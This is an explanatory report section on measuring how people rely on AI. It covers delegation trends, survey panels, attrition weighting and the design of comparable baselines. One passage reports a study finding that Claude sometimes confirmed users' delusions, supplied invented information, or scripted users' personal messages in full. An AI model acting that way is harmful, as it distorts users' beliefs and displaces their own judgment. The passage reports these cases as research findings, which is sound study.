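Changes in who uses a service can reverse a trend completely. Suppose a chatbot has regular users, who delegate a lot, and casual users, who mostly ask for facts. Over a year both groups delegate more, but many more casual users join:

| | Regular users | Casual users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, first year | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
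| Directive, first year | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Conversations, second year | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Directive, second year | 45% | 25% | 33% |

The directive share rose by five points in each group and fell by three points overall. To correct for this, a researcher can apply the second year's rates to the first year's mix of users:

0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 25 = 41

Comparing this with the first year's 36% recovers the five-point rise. The comparison requires the company to publish the rates by group and define the groups the same way each time.

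Claude's users differ from those in the hypothetical example. According to the Business Data Solutions summary, 38.1% of conversations in February 2026 were directive among people who had signed up within the past six months, compared with 29.4% among longer-term users. At those rates, each ten-point increase in newcomers' share of conversations would raise Claude's overall directive share by about 0.9 points, even if nobody changed how they used Claude. If newcomers also delegated more in autumn 2025, their arrival can't explain the fall from 39% to 32% and may have offset part of it.

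The gap is also evidence against the idea that the earlier rise happened because people learn to delegate as they gain experience. Anthropic acknowledges that the finding contradicts its hypothesis from the year before. But experienced users may have been different from the start, since early adopters were often technical people with complicated work. Those who disliked the results have also left, so they are missing from the data. The users who stayed may have moved their most routine delegation to Claude Code and kept using the chat window for tasks that need discussion. Comparing new and experienced users in a single week can't separate these explanations, but following the same accounts across all of Anthropic's products would help.

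Geography causes a similar problem. Appel and colleagues found that, after adjusting for task type, users in countries with low Claude use delegated whole tasks more often than users in countries with high use. If Claude spreads quickly in low-use countries, its worldwide directive share could rise even if the share within each country stays the same.

### Personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations

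Most work in the index is done for an employer or customer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a more personal risk, that conversations could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't fit their own values. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, had AI models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for this risk.

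They defined three types, each with four levels from none to severe:

| Type | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to the AI, across areas of life | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |

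The third type comes closest to delegation. In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to. Claude wrote the exact messages, including emojis, and gave instructions such as waiting three to four hours before replying. The users appeared to send the messages with few or no changes. They still set the goal and sent the messages themselves, but Claude did nearly everything in between.

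These are rates of potential harm. Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe what people valued, and they usually couldn't see what people did next. In 0.018% of conversations, they found signs that someone had actually acted against their own values, for example by later expressing regret about a message. The true rate is probably higher, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

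The risk was much higher in some subjects than others. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three types, and so did around 5% of those on health. In software development, which made up some 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%. The overall average depends heavily on how much of the sample is about software development. If more programmers move to Claude Code, the average for Claude.ai will rise even if conversations about relationships don't change.

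Such low rates are also sensitive to classification errors. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the system wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 cases would be false. More than 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is good agreement for a four-level scale but doesn't rule out an error rate of one in 2,000. A first filter also wrongly discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe on the study's measures.

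The rates also can't be converted into a share of people. If severe reality distortion occurred at random, about 53% of users who have 1,000 conversations a year would experience it at least once. If it happened mostly to a few people in long, repeated exchanges, nearly everyone else would never encounter it. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they couldn't tell which was the case. They would also have missed someone who asks for one decision per conversation, twenty times a day.

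One week in December can't show a trend, so Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations on which users had chosen to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common in these conversations, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The rise could also have occurred because satisfied users became more inclined to leave feedback. People gave a thumbs-up to moderate or severe cases more often than to other conversations, so these cases would then make up more of the feedback data without becoming more common in ordinary use.

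Sharma and colleagues distinguish all this from delegation itself. A person can defer to someone else's judgment and remain true to their own values, and losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower anyone who has satellite navigation. It makes sense for a baseline to keep the two separate as well, because recording who carried out each step doesn't depend on a theory of authentic values. Researchers who have such a theory can apply it to the records later.

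### What people say they would hand over

Researchers can ask survey respondents about decisions they have not yet had the chance to delegate, such as letting an agent negotiate a salary. The answers are useful now, while few people have delegated such decisions, but "an AI agent" will probably mean something different to people by 2034. The question should therefore describe the system, including how often it makes mistakes and whether the person can undo its decision. If someone refuses an agent that gets one booking in 50 wrong, researchers can then repeat the same offer in each later wave.

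Anthropic's survey of its own users suggests that willingness also depends on experience. Those who used Claude in the most automated way also thought AI could do more of their work. A study can rely less on imagination by giving participants a real choice. They could receive ten small tasks, with a payment for each correct result, and decide which to do themselves and which to leave to a fixed advisor whose accuracy they know. The share they hand over would then measure their behaviour, at least in the conditions of the study.

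The remaining danger is that the people answering the question change. Researchers in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed a US panel in six waves between September 2024 and July 2025. The sample shrank from 1,007 people to 514, while the share who used AI rose from 76% to 89%. It looks as if more than half of the non-users had started using AI in ten months. But dropout alone could have produced the same figures:

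Users who left: 1 − (514 × 0.89) ÷ (1,007 × 0.76) ≈ 40%

Non-users who left: 1 − (514 × 0.11) ÷ (1,007 × 0.24) ≈ 77%

If 40% of users and 77% of non-users had dropped out, the share of users would have risen by 13 points even if nobody had started using AI. People with no interest in AI may well tire sooner of answering questions about it, but a gap that wide would be surprising. If both groups had dropped out at the same rate, about 54% of the remaining non-users would have had to become users to produce the same rise. The rise probably came partly from uneven dropout and partly from people starting to use AI.

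To check whether the rise is real, a researcher can look up the first-wave answers of the 514 people who stayed. If 89% of them already used AI in September 2024, the apparent rise came from non-users dropping out, but if 76% did, use rose among those who stayed. Willingness to delegate also needs this comparison, because people who would never hand a decision to AI are also likely to be the ones who leave. Statistical corrections for attrition can help, but this first check requires only the answers already on file.

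### What would have happened without AI

A record that AI wrote an email or chose a hotel doesn't show what would have happened without AI. The person might have done the task alone, asked somebody else, or not bothered. Suppose someone delegates 100 tasks to AI in a month, and would otherwise have done 50 of them alone, passed 20 to a colleague and skipped 30. All 100 are delegation, but only 50 moved from the person's own judgment to the AI's. For another 20, the person relied on AI instead of a colleague. The remaining 30 are extra work of the kind that METR's respondents described, which is quick to do with AI and perhaps not worth much.

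The Economic Index contains a rough measure of this. Claude estimates from each conversation whether the user could have completed the task without it. It judged that users could have done so 96% of the time for everyday personal tasks and 82% of the time for software development. These are guesses based only on a transcript, and Anthropic regards its measures as accurate in direction rather than exact. They also cover only what people could have done, so they don't show whether the woman with the headache, who could have phoned the clinic herself, would have done so.

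In May 2026, Padmakumar and colleagues proposed a counterfactual measure, the Offloading Score, in a study of 40 people. That sample can help test a method but is too small for a population baseline, since even a simple share of around 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points.

A larger study could estimate the counterfactual by randomly making AI available for some decisions and withholding it for others, then comparing who carried out each step. Here are invented results for planning a family trip:

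| Step carried out by the person | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed the options | 90% | 35% | −55 points |
| Made the final choice | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
| Checked the booking | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

Asking only who decided would show a modest change of 15 points and miss the larger change in who came up with the possibilities. The column without AI also matters because it shows that 40% of people didn't check bookings they made alone, which it would be wrong to blame on AI.

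However, withholding AI for an afternoon will produce different results in 2034 than in 2026. Today, a person whose agent is unavailable will probably plan the trip by hand. After eight years of delegating, the same person may wait until the agent is working again, or leave the trip unplanned. People would then carry out few of the steps themselves with or without AI, so the measured difference would shrink towards zero even as they became more dependent. Researchers should therefore also count how many people put off the decision when the AI is unavailable.

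## Existing panels and what each can serve for

The large surveys with questions about AI mostly record how often people use it and how they feel about it. They rarely record whether people followed its advice, noticed its mistakes or could have managed without it. Their usefulness to a researcher in 2034 depends mainly on whether they follow the same people over time and whether they test people's abilities or rely on self-reports.

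### Pew's panel and the people who don't use chatbots

The American Trends Panel is a group of US adults whom Pew Research Center surveys repeatedly. The center gets most of its money from its parent organisation, the Pew Charitable Trusts. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the exact questions and results for 5,119 panel members who answered between 17 and 23 February 2026. The center normally lets registered users download the individual answers some time after it publishes a report.

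Pew asked which chatbots people use, what they use them for, how confident they are in using them, and whether chatbots help or hurt things such as their creativity. Among chatbot users, 42% use them for medical advice and 20% for emotional support or advice. Pew did not ask whether users acted on the advice.

Since December 2022, Pew has asked people how often they interact with AI. In the first survey, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 28% said they did so at least several times a day. The figure was 22% in February 2024 and 36% in February 2026. Few of the 28% can have meant chatbots, so the series reflects changes in what people count as AI as well as changes in behaviour.

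Pew also asked people for the first type of AI they thought of, and 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and fewer than 0.5% named AI agents. If Pew repeats the question in 2034, researchers will have some evidence of how much the meaning of "AI" has changed, which is one form of response shift.

The 2,502 panelists who said they don't use chatbots may be the most valuable for a baseline. Of these, 20% thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year, and 40% said it was not at all likely. Pew could test both groups' unaided judgment now.

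It would have to ask about more than chatbots, though. Among all adults, 60% read the AI summaries above search results and 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% read the summaries without using a chatbot, which is more than a fifth of those who don't use chatbots.

### What Gallup and Annenberg learn by returning to the same people

Gallup runs a panel of US employees. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses answers from more than 30,000 of them, collected between 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. The share who used AI frequently (at least several times a week) rose from under 10% to over 27%. After 2024, this growth came mostly from occasional users becoming frequent ones rather than from people taking up AI for the first time, which separate samples could not have shown because they don't track the same people.

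The panel also shows that comparing different people at one time can be misleading. Makridis studied whether frequent AI use goes with greater engagement at work, and whether this depends on the employer having a clear AI strategy. In the pooled data, a clear strategy improved the relationship between frequent use and engagement by 0.213 standard deviations. When Makridis followed changes in the same person over time, the figure was 0.064.

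About 70% of the apparent effect disappeared, probably because much of it reflected lasting differences between people who work under clear strategies and those who don't. Errors in people's answers may also explain some of the drop, since they tend to weaken estimates based on changes within individuals. But a single survey comparing the skills of AI users and non-users could be off by a similar amount.

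Gallup's panel does not test skill, and it measures trust in a company's leaders rather than in AI. It covers employees, so it is a poor source on students and retired people. Gallup owns the data and some of the questions, and nobody may reproduce its standard set of engagement questions without written consent. Makridis, who works at Gallup, had its permission, but a researcher who wants to continue the series in 2034 will depend on Gallup.

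The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has a much smaller panel. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,330 US adults interviewed in February and March and 1,320 interviewed in June and July. Of the first group, 1,241 were interviewed again, a retention rate of 93% over four months. The Tübingen panel, by comparison, lost about half its members in ten months.

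Annenberg asked how often people used AI, how much they had heard about it, and what they thought of its likely effects, regulation and data centres. It published detailed tables, including one that shows how much precision a panel adds. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by about 12 points between the waves. Treating the waves as separate samples gives a confidence interval 9.7 points wide, while using each person's own change gives one 7.1 points wide. Separate samples would need nearly twice as many people to be as precise:

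(9.7 ÷ 7.1)² ≈ 1.9

The answers about use show a puzzling decline. The share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Both changes are too large to plausibly be due to chance. They contrast with SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), a twice-monthly tracker sold by subscription, in which weekly use had risen to 65% by May.

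New participants are unlikely to explain the fall. The number of non-users in Annenberg's sample rose by 58, and only 79 people were new, so at least 58 of those 79 would have had to be non-users to account for the whole rise. Most of the change must have come from people who changed their answers. Perhaps they used AI less in the summer, when many students and teachers are off, in which case both surveys could be right. Or they may have stopped noticing some of the AI they used.

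People's answers about frequency of use correlated at 0.66 between the two waves. Real changes and careless answers both lower this correlation, and two waves aren't enough to tell them apart. A third wave can help, because the random error from careless answers lowers the correlation by the same amount however far apart the waves are, while real change usually lowers it more over a longer gap.

### Polls with new samples

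Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has begun a monthly poll. The first wave, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), covers 2,015 US adults interviewed between 9 and 11 October. Epoch plans to repeat the core questions in each wave, but not to follow the same people. The polling firm Ipsos draws the sample from a large panel that it recruits by postal address. As a check on attention, the list of AI services includes a fictitious one, and Ipsos removes people who claim to use it. Anyone can download and reuse the individual answers.

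An earlier Epoch survey comes closer to measuring reliance. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July about ten work tasks, such as analysing data and maintaining records. Ipsos (2026) found them by screening a representative sample of 1,747 adults for employment. Of these workers, 20% said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

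That 20% measures work that moved from other people to AI, so it leaves out anything the respondents used to do or decide themselves. The questions about editing are more relevant to deference. Workers said they used 6% of AI outputs unchanged and about 60% with only minor edits. But someone who reads an output carefully and finds nothing wrong gives the same answer as someone who never reads it, and the survey doesn't measure how many outputs contained errors.

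Epoch's series effectively begins in October 2026 because its earlier polls used different questions. People now report their use over the "past 7 days" instead of the "past week", and the scale for days of use stops at "5 or more". A different firm also adjusted the results of the poll in Epoch AI (2025) to represent registered voters rather than all adults.

In August, Epoch AI removed the industry and occupation columns from the individual answers to its March poll, possibly to protect people's privacy (Epoch AI, 2026). Anyone who downloads the file today can no longer compare occupations. The poll's date is also uncertain, because Epoch says it surveyed 2,021 adults on 3–5 March, while Ipsos gives 3–6 April for what appears to be the same poll. This one-month difference matters because use is changing by several percentage points in a season.

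The Elon University polls ask more directly about reliance than any of the others. Rainie and Anderson surveyed 1,505 US adults between 14 and 18 May 2026, including 1,163 users of large language models. Of the users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. News reports could easily turn this into 39% of Americans. If the question covered the 65% of adults who had used a model in the past week, it would be about a quarter of adults:

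0.39 × 0.65 ≈ 0.25

To answer the question, people must judge both whether they have changed and whether the change is excessive, and they may be wrong about either. Only 8% of users said AI had worsened their critical thinking, and 42% said it had improved it. So at least 31% of users felt increasingly overdependent without reporting a decline in their critical thinking. They may be right, since a person can rely on a tool without losing the skill, or they may not have noticed a decline.

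Rainie and Anderson also found that 73% of users follow AI recommendations at least sometimes and that 66% check answers against other sources. These figures are useful records of how people saw their own use of AI in 2026, but they are too vague to compare with weight-of-advice measurements.

### Anthropic's survey of its own users

Companies that run chatbots can compare people's answers with their use, which none of these pollsters can do. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched the Economic Index Survey, which asks Claude users how AI is changing their work and what they expect next. Each month the company invites a new random group of people whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old. The survey is therefore a repeated cross-section, although the company could in principle follow respondents' accounts.

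For the first results, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. An AI system classified up to 20 sessions per person as automated or not. This measures one kind of delegation directly, but only roughly for any individual. If half of someone's sessions are automated, the estimate has a standard error of about 11 points with 20 sessions and about 22 points with five, the minimum for inclusion.

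The survey found that 68% of respondents felt they learned more with AI, and that people who automated more of their sessions were about as likely to say this as everyone else. Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and don't rule out skill loss. Giving the same people a short test without AI would be far more informative, because the company already knows how they use Claude.

The sample differs greatly from the working population. Computer and mathematical occupations make up roughly 30% of respondents but 4% of US employment, and only 12% of respondents are women. Weighting can correct the balance of occupations and sexes, but it can't add people who never use Claude, so the survey has no comparison group of non-users.

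It also misses people who stopped using Claude. Suppose 1,000 people start using Claude, 300 of them feel they are learning less, and half of those 300 stop. If everyone else stays, a survey of the remaining 850 will find 150 who feel they are learning less, or 18% instead of 30%. Anthropic's exclusion of infrequent users could have a similar effect, since people who are losing interest may use Claude less before they leave.

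Company ownership creates different problems. Anthropic chooses the questions, holds the linked records and decides what to publish, and it says it will use the answers to improve its products. It has a commercial interest in the finding that people who delegate most are the most optimistic about their careers. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and the company itself published the caveat about skill erosion. But outsiders can't rerun the analysis without the linked records, and they can't continue the series if Anthropic stops running it.

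### A hundred-year study that is still being prepared

The American Institutes for Research, a US non-profit organisation, announced a 100-year national study in March 2026 in *AIR Launches the AI Century Study*. The study will begin with children who are growing up with AI, along with their families, and will return to the same families at regular intervals. Researchers will combine surveys and interviews with school, employment and health records where appropriate, according to the organisation's *The AI Century Study*. The organisation is paying for the study itself at first and expects other funders to join.

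So far the study has funding, a general design and a leader. After the launch, the American Institutes for Research (AIR) published a job notice, *Project Director, AI Century Study*, that listed intellectual leadership on study design among the duties, so important choices were probably still open. On 14 October 2026, AIR announced that the neuroscientist Gaya Dowling had taken over the study. The announcement described data collection as still to come. Neither it nor the study's website gives a sample size, a date for the first interviews or a list of tests.

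The study is deliberately non-experimental, so researchers will observe how much AI children use without trying to change it. That is sensible for a study of whole childhoods, but it leaves parents to decide which children get more exposure. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti, 2026) analysed surveys from 2025 and 2026 of about 1,000 US parents and 1,800 teenagers, drawn from the American Life Panel of the research organisation RAND. Parents with higher incomes used AI more and encouraged their teenagers to do the same. If children who use a lot of AI read better in 2040, their parents' income may be part of the reason.

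The study plans to include places with very different access to technology, which would help separate the two. Testing the children before they start using AI on their own would help more. Since the study will enrol whole families, it could also test the parents for skill atrophy.

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which Dowling used to lead, may be more useful for the next few years. Funded by the US National Institutes of Health, it has followed nearly 12,000 young people since they were nine or ten. Researchers tested their memory, attention and vocabulary at the start, several years before ChatGPT, and have repeated some of the tests since. If the study records AI use in enough detail, researchers will be able to compare heavy and light users who started with similar scores. The tests don't cover practical judgment, such as deciding whether a headache needs a doctor.

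### Unaided scores from before chatbots

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills is the best existing record of what adults could do without AI. It tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies, mostly between September 2022 and the middle of 2023. Participants did reading, numeracy and problem-solving tasks on a tablet, usually at home, with an interviewer in the room. The tests therefore measured unaided skill, at a time when few people had used a chatbot for long. Researchers can download individual results for most countries for free.

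The OECD settled the survey's questions before ChatGPT appeared, so they cover computer use but not chatbots. Each round also tests new people, so researchers won't be able to see whether individuals who took up AI lost skill, but they could compare occupations. If accountants' and nurses' numeracy scores had moved together until 2023, and accountants' scores then fell further than nurses', AI would be one possible explanation.

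Between the first round, which most countries held in 2011 and 2012, and the second in 2023, average literacy rose significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and in many countries it fell. Anyone who compares only 2023 with the next round may therefore blame AI for a decline that started before it. Problem-solving scores can't be compared between the first two rounds, because the OECD replaced that test.

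The OECD's PISA test provides a similar record for 15-year-olds. About 690,000 students in 81 countries and economies took it in 2022, nearly all before ChatGPT came out. They answered questions in mathematics, reading and science under supervision at school. The OECD tested new students in 2025 and plans to do so again in 2029. The 15-year-olds of 2029 were eight or nine when ChatGPT appeared, so comparing them with the 2022 students could reveal skills that fewer students acquire.

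But the students tested in 2022 had also been through the pandemic. The average mathematics score in OECD countries had dropped by a record 15 points since 2018. A recovery in scores by 2029 could hide a loss due to AI, so researchers should use several earlier rounds rather than treat 2022 as normal.

In 2029 PISA will add a test of media and AI literacy. Depending on the tasks, it may show how well students judge whether information is credible, which is close to trust calibration. PISA had no equivalent test in 2022, so the results can't be compared with that year's. PISA doesn't normally follow its students over time, but Australia has tracked several groups of them into their twenties, and other countries could do the same with the students they test in 2029.

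### Household panels outside the United States

Survey teams in several countries have interviewed the same households every year for decades. Britain's Understanding Society, Germany's Socio-Economic Panel and Australia's HILDA survey cover work, income, health and education, so they can describe people's lives before AI far better than a new study could. Researchers can apply for access to the individual data.

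All three have also given some members short cognitive tests. Understanding Society tested memory, verbal fluency and number skills between 2011 and 2013, and HILDA tested memory and mental speed in 2012 and 2016. These scores are a baseline from well before chatbots, against which the same people could be retested. Some abilities decline with age whether or not a person uses AI, so researchers would have to compare people of the same age who used AI to different degrees.

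They would also have to repeat the tests with an interviewer present, although Understanding Society now collects many of its answers online.

The German panel asked workers around 2020 whether they used systems that recognise speech, images or text. Their answers are a rare record of exposure to AI before ChatGPT, but the questions describe older software and would need to run alongside new ones. The Dutch LISS panel is probably the easiest place to add an experiment, because outside researchers can submit their own questionnaires. Its members come from a random sample of households, and the panel lends a computer to those who need one.

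### What the sources measure

In the table, "direct" means that researchers observed behaviour or scored a task, and "self-report" means that people described their own behaviour or ability. Questions about how often people use AI count as neither, because they measure none of the four things the table covers. No source, including the Oxford Internet Institute report, measures trust calibration directly, because none records both which AI answers people accepted and which were right.

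| Source | Deference | Trust calibration | Unaided skill | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, American Trends Panel | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gallup Workforce Panel, in Makridis | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Self-report (automating routine work) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Elon University polls, in Rainie and Anderson | Self-report (following recommendations) | Self-report (checking answers) | Self-report (effect on critical thinking) | Self-report (building an agent) |
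| Epoch AI, July worker survey | Self-report (editing of AI output) | Nothing | Nothing | Self-report |
| Anthropic, Economic Index Survey | Nothing | Nothing | Self-report (learning) | Direct, within Claude only |
| AI Century Study | No data yet | No data yet | No data yet | No data yet |
| Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study | Nothing | Nothing | Direct (cognitive tests) | Nothing |
| OECD Survey of Adult Skills | Nothing | Nothing | Direct | Nothing |
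| PISA | Nothing | Nothing; possibly direct from 2029 | Direct | Nothing |
| British, German and Australian household panels | Nothing | Nothing | Direct (short cognitive tests) | Nothing |

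## How to set a baseline that stays comparable

None of the existing surveys can supply a baseline for deference or trust calibration, so researchers will have to collect new data. If a study is repeated in 2030 and gives a different number, the difference will be hard to interpret, because the AI, the meaning of the questions and the people in the sample will have changed along with people's behaviour.

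### An old advisor beside a current one

Suppose a 2026 sample gets advice on some written cases from a current chatbot and follows it 60% of the time. In 2030 a new sample follows the advice of that year's chatbot on the same cases 75% of the time. People may have become more willing to follow AI, or the chatbot may have become more convincing. Researchers who saved the 2026 answers can find out by showing them, unchanged, to a random half of the 2030 sample. Say those people follow them 65% of the time:

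| | Advice from the 2026 chatbot | Advice from the 2030 chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People in 2026 | 60% | Impossible to measure |
| People in 2030 | 65% | 75% |

Change in people: 65 − 60 = 5 points

Change in the system: 75 − 65 = 10 points

A baseline needs both a fixed advisor and a current one. Without the saved answers, which serve as the fixed advisor, the researchers might have attributed all 15 points to people. But a study that used only the saved answers would have missed the 75% figure, which is the best estimate of how often people follow AI in 2030.

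Attributing five points to the change in people and ten to the chatbot's improvement depends on the empty cell. If people in 2026 would have followed the 2030 chatbot 72% of the time, its improvement would account for 12 points and the change in people for only 3. The five points measure only how much more readily people follow advice of 2026 quality. A small study would also estimate that change imprecisely. With 1,000 people in each group and one case per person, the true change could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points, so each participant should judge several cases.

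The main weakness of a fixed advisor is that old answers may look dated. Readers in 2030 may notice a medicine that pharmacies no longer sell, or a style of writing that chatbots have dropped, and follow the advice less for that reason. If the 65% would have been 69% without this effect, people would really account for 9 of the 15 points.

Researchers can limit the problem by choosing cases whose right answers are unlikely to change and by showing all advice as plain text of similar length. They should also ask participants in every wave how up to date the advice seemed. Every few years they could archive a new set of answers and use it alongside the old one for a wave, much as statistical offices do when they replace the goods in a price index. Linking a new set to the old one adds sampling error each time, so it makes sense to keep the original set for as long as participants take it seriously.

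Participants also can't ask follow-up questions when the answers are saved. For the *Talk2AI* dataset (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic, such as climate change, with one AI model in four weekly sessions. Keeping the same model available is feasible for a month, but one of the four models used was GPT-4o, which OpenAI is retiring. To repeat such conversations in 2034, researchers would have to run an open-weight model on their own computers and preserve the software and settings along with the weights.

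### Questions that keep their meaning

Anchor questions keep the same wording, answer options and position in the questionnaire in every wave. New questions should come after them so that they can't influence answers to the anchor questions. Keeping the anchor questions identical prevents the kind of confusion that arose when the Elon University poll changed its question about using language models.

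Even an identical question can come to mean something else. Researchers can check for this with tests of measurement invariance, which apply to scales that measure one attitude with several questions. The tests assume that each answer depends on the attitude in a simple way:

answer = starting level + weight × trust + random error

In a hypothetical survey, people rate the statement "I would let an AI system act for me" from 1 to 7. In 2026 the statement's starting level is 2 and its weight is 0.5, so someone whose trust is 4 answers 4 on average. By 2030 everyone's appointments go through an agent and the statement sounds less daring, which raises its starting level to 2.6. The same person now answers 4.6 on average, though their trust is still 4. A researcher who still used the 2026 starting level and weight would conclude that trust had risen from 4 to 5.2.

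*Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), which develops a scale of problematic AI use, sets out the usual tests of invariance. Configural invariance means the same questions belong together in both groups, and metric invariance means they also have the same weights. Scalar invariance requires the same starting levels too, and researchers need it before they can safely compare averages. They add these restrictions one at a time and check whether the model fits the answers noticeably worse. A common rule is that the comparative fit index, a standard measure of fit, should drop by no more than 0.01 at each stage.

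*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports that its scale has scalar invariance between men and women, between students whose parents did and did not go to college, and between science and other subjects. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), by contrast, some questions had different starting levels across nationalities, so the researchers had to let those levels vary. Nationalities can still be compared if enough of the other questions have the same starting levels across them, which is a good reason to measure trust with eight questions instead of one.

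Those tests compared groups at a single time, whereas a baseline has to stay comparable over years. Carrillo and colleagues did test their trust scale across the four weeks of their study. They had already dropped one of its eight questions because it fitted badly with the rest. When they first validated the scale, they also left out the 69 participants, out of 770, who had never heard of language models like ChatGPT. By 2034 such people will be very rare, so an average that leaves them out will cover a different part of the population.

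The tests also can't distinguish a real rise in trust from the starting levels of all eight questions rising together. To help tell them apart, researchers could ask participants to read about an imaginary woman who asks a chatbot about her health three times a week and usually does what it suggests, then rate how much she relies on AI. Because the description stays the same, lower ratings in 2030 than in 2026 would probably mean that people's standards had changed, and researchers could adjust people's ratings of themselves accordingly.

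### Who takes part and who leaves

Volunteers for online surveys use AI more than other people do, and nobody knows how large that gap will be in 2034. A probability sample avoids this problem by giving nearly everyone a known chance of selection, usually through a random draw of home addresses, but the people selected can still decline. Pew Research Center recruits its panel this way, and the cumulative response rate for its February 2026 survey was 3%, after accounting for people who declined to join, dropped out or skipped the survey. Such a sample can still be badly wrong about AI use if people who are more willing to answer surveys are also more willing to use chatbots. But the researchers at least know whom they invited, and can compare those who joined with official population figures.

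Participants also drop out of long-running surveys. In *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) give examples from well-funded US panels. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which began in 1968, had lost nearly half of its original members by 1989, some of them through death. A panel run by the American National Election Studies lost 36% in less than a year. In the Tübingen survey of AI use, non-users seem to have dropped out fastest.

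The usual correction is to weight each remaining person by the inverse of their chance of staying in. Suppose a panel starts with 500 frequent AI users and 500 people who rarely use it. By 2030, 400 of the frequent users remain and average 50% on a test of unaided skill. Only 200 of the others remain, and they average 60%:

| | Frequent users | Rare users |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying | 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8 | 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4 |
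| Weight | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 |
| People they stand for | 400 × 1.25 = 500 | 200 × 2.5 = 500 |

The simple average of the 600 who remain is 53.3%. The weighted average is 55%, the same as if each group still had its 500 members. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, since the 600 people give about as much information as 533 equally weighted people would.

Weighting also assumes that, within each group, the people who left are like the people who stayed. If the 300 rare users who left would have averaged 66%, the true figure for the whole panel is 56.8%, and the weights can't correct for that. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", a confusing name because it allows people to leave for reasons the researchers have measured. Deng and colleagues warn that age, sex and education alone are unlikely to be enough. Researchers running a panel on reliance should therefore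 also build the weights from earlier AI use, skill scores and attitudes, all of which they have to record in the first wave.

Researchers cannot tell from the panel alone whether the assumption holds, but they can check it with a refreshment sample of new people, selected at random and interviewed in the same wave. If the new people average 57% and the weighted panel 55%, the weights may have missed a reason for leaving, or panel members may answer differently because they have taken the test before.

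The new people can also help correct the estimate. Deng and colleagues simulated a panel of 10,000 whose members were more or less likely to leave depending on what their second answer would have been. They set the strength of the link between people's first and second answers at 0.70, then tried to recover it. The standard assumption gave an average estimate of 0.84, while a model that also used a refreshment sample of 5,000 gave 0.70. But that model assumes that the effect of the second answer on leaving doesn't depend on the first. For a panel recruited in 2026, refreshment samples also add people who immigrate or reach adulthood later.

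### Age, period and birth cohort

Even a panel that loses nobody gets older. Say researchers test how well people judge symptoms without AI, and get these averages:

| Age when tested | 2026 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 52% |
| 38 | 60% | 52% |

Two explanations fit these figures equally well. The obvious one is a period effect, meaning that something about those eight years, perhaps AI, lowered everyone's score by 8 points. The other is that the period had no effect, but people lost a point with each year of age, and people born in each year scored a point lower, at the same age, than those born the year before. In 2026 the 38-year-olds would then have lost 8 more points to ageing than the 30-year-olds, but their 8-point advantage from being born eight years earlier would have offset that loss.

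A person's birth year is the calendar year minus their age, so any two of these fix the third. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that a researcher can therefore add any number to both the age and birth-year trends, subtract it from the calendar-year trend, and predict exactly the same scores. A larger sample doesn't help, because infinitely many combinations of trends fit the data equally well, as *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains. Following the same people doesn't help either, because they all get a year older every calendar year.

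The problem affects only straight-line trends. If scores at every age stayed level until 2028 and then fell, steady effects of ageing and steady differences between generations couldn't produce the bend. Researchers need several waves, including some from before the bend, to see it.

Researchers have to add an assumption to estimate the steady part, and it is best to state it openly. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumes that exclusion rises with age, has fallen over time and is lower among people born later, then reports the full range of trends consistent with those assumptions. In the example above, if earlier studies showed that ageing between 30 and 38 changes scores by at most 0.2 points a year in either direction, the period effect would be a loss of 6.4 to 9.6 points. Attributing that loss to AI would still require a comparison group.

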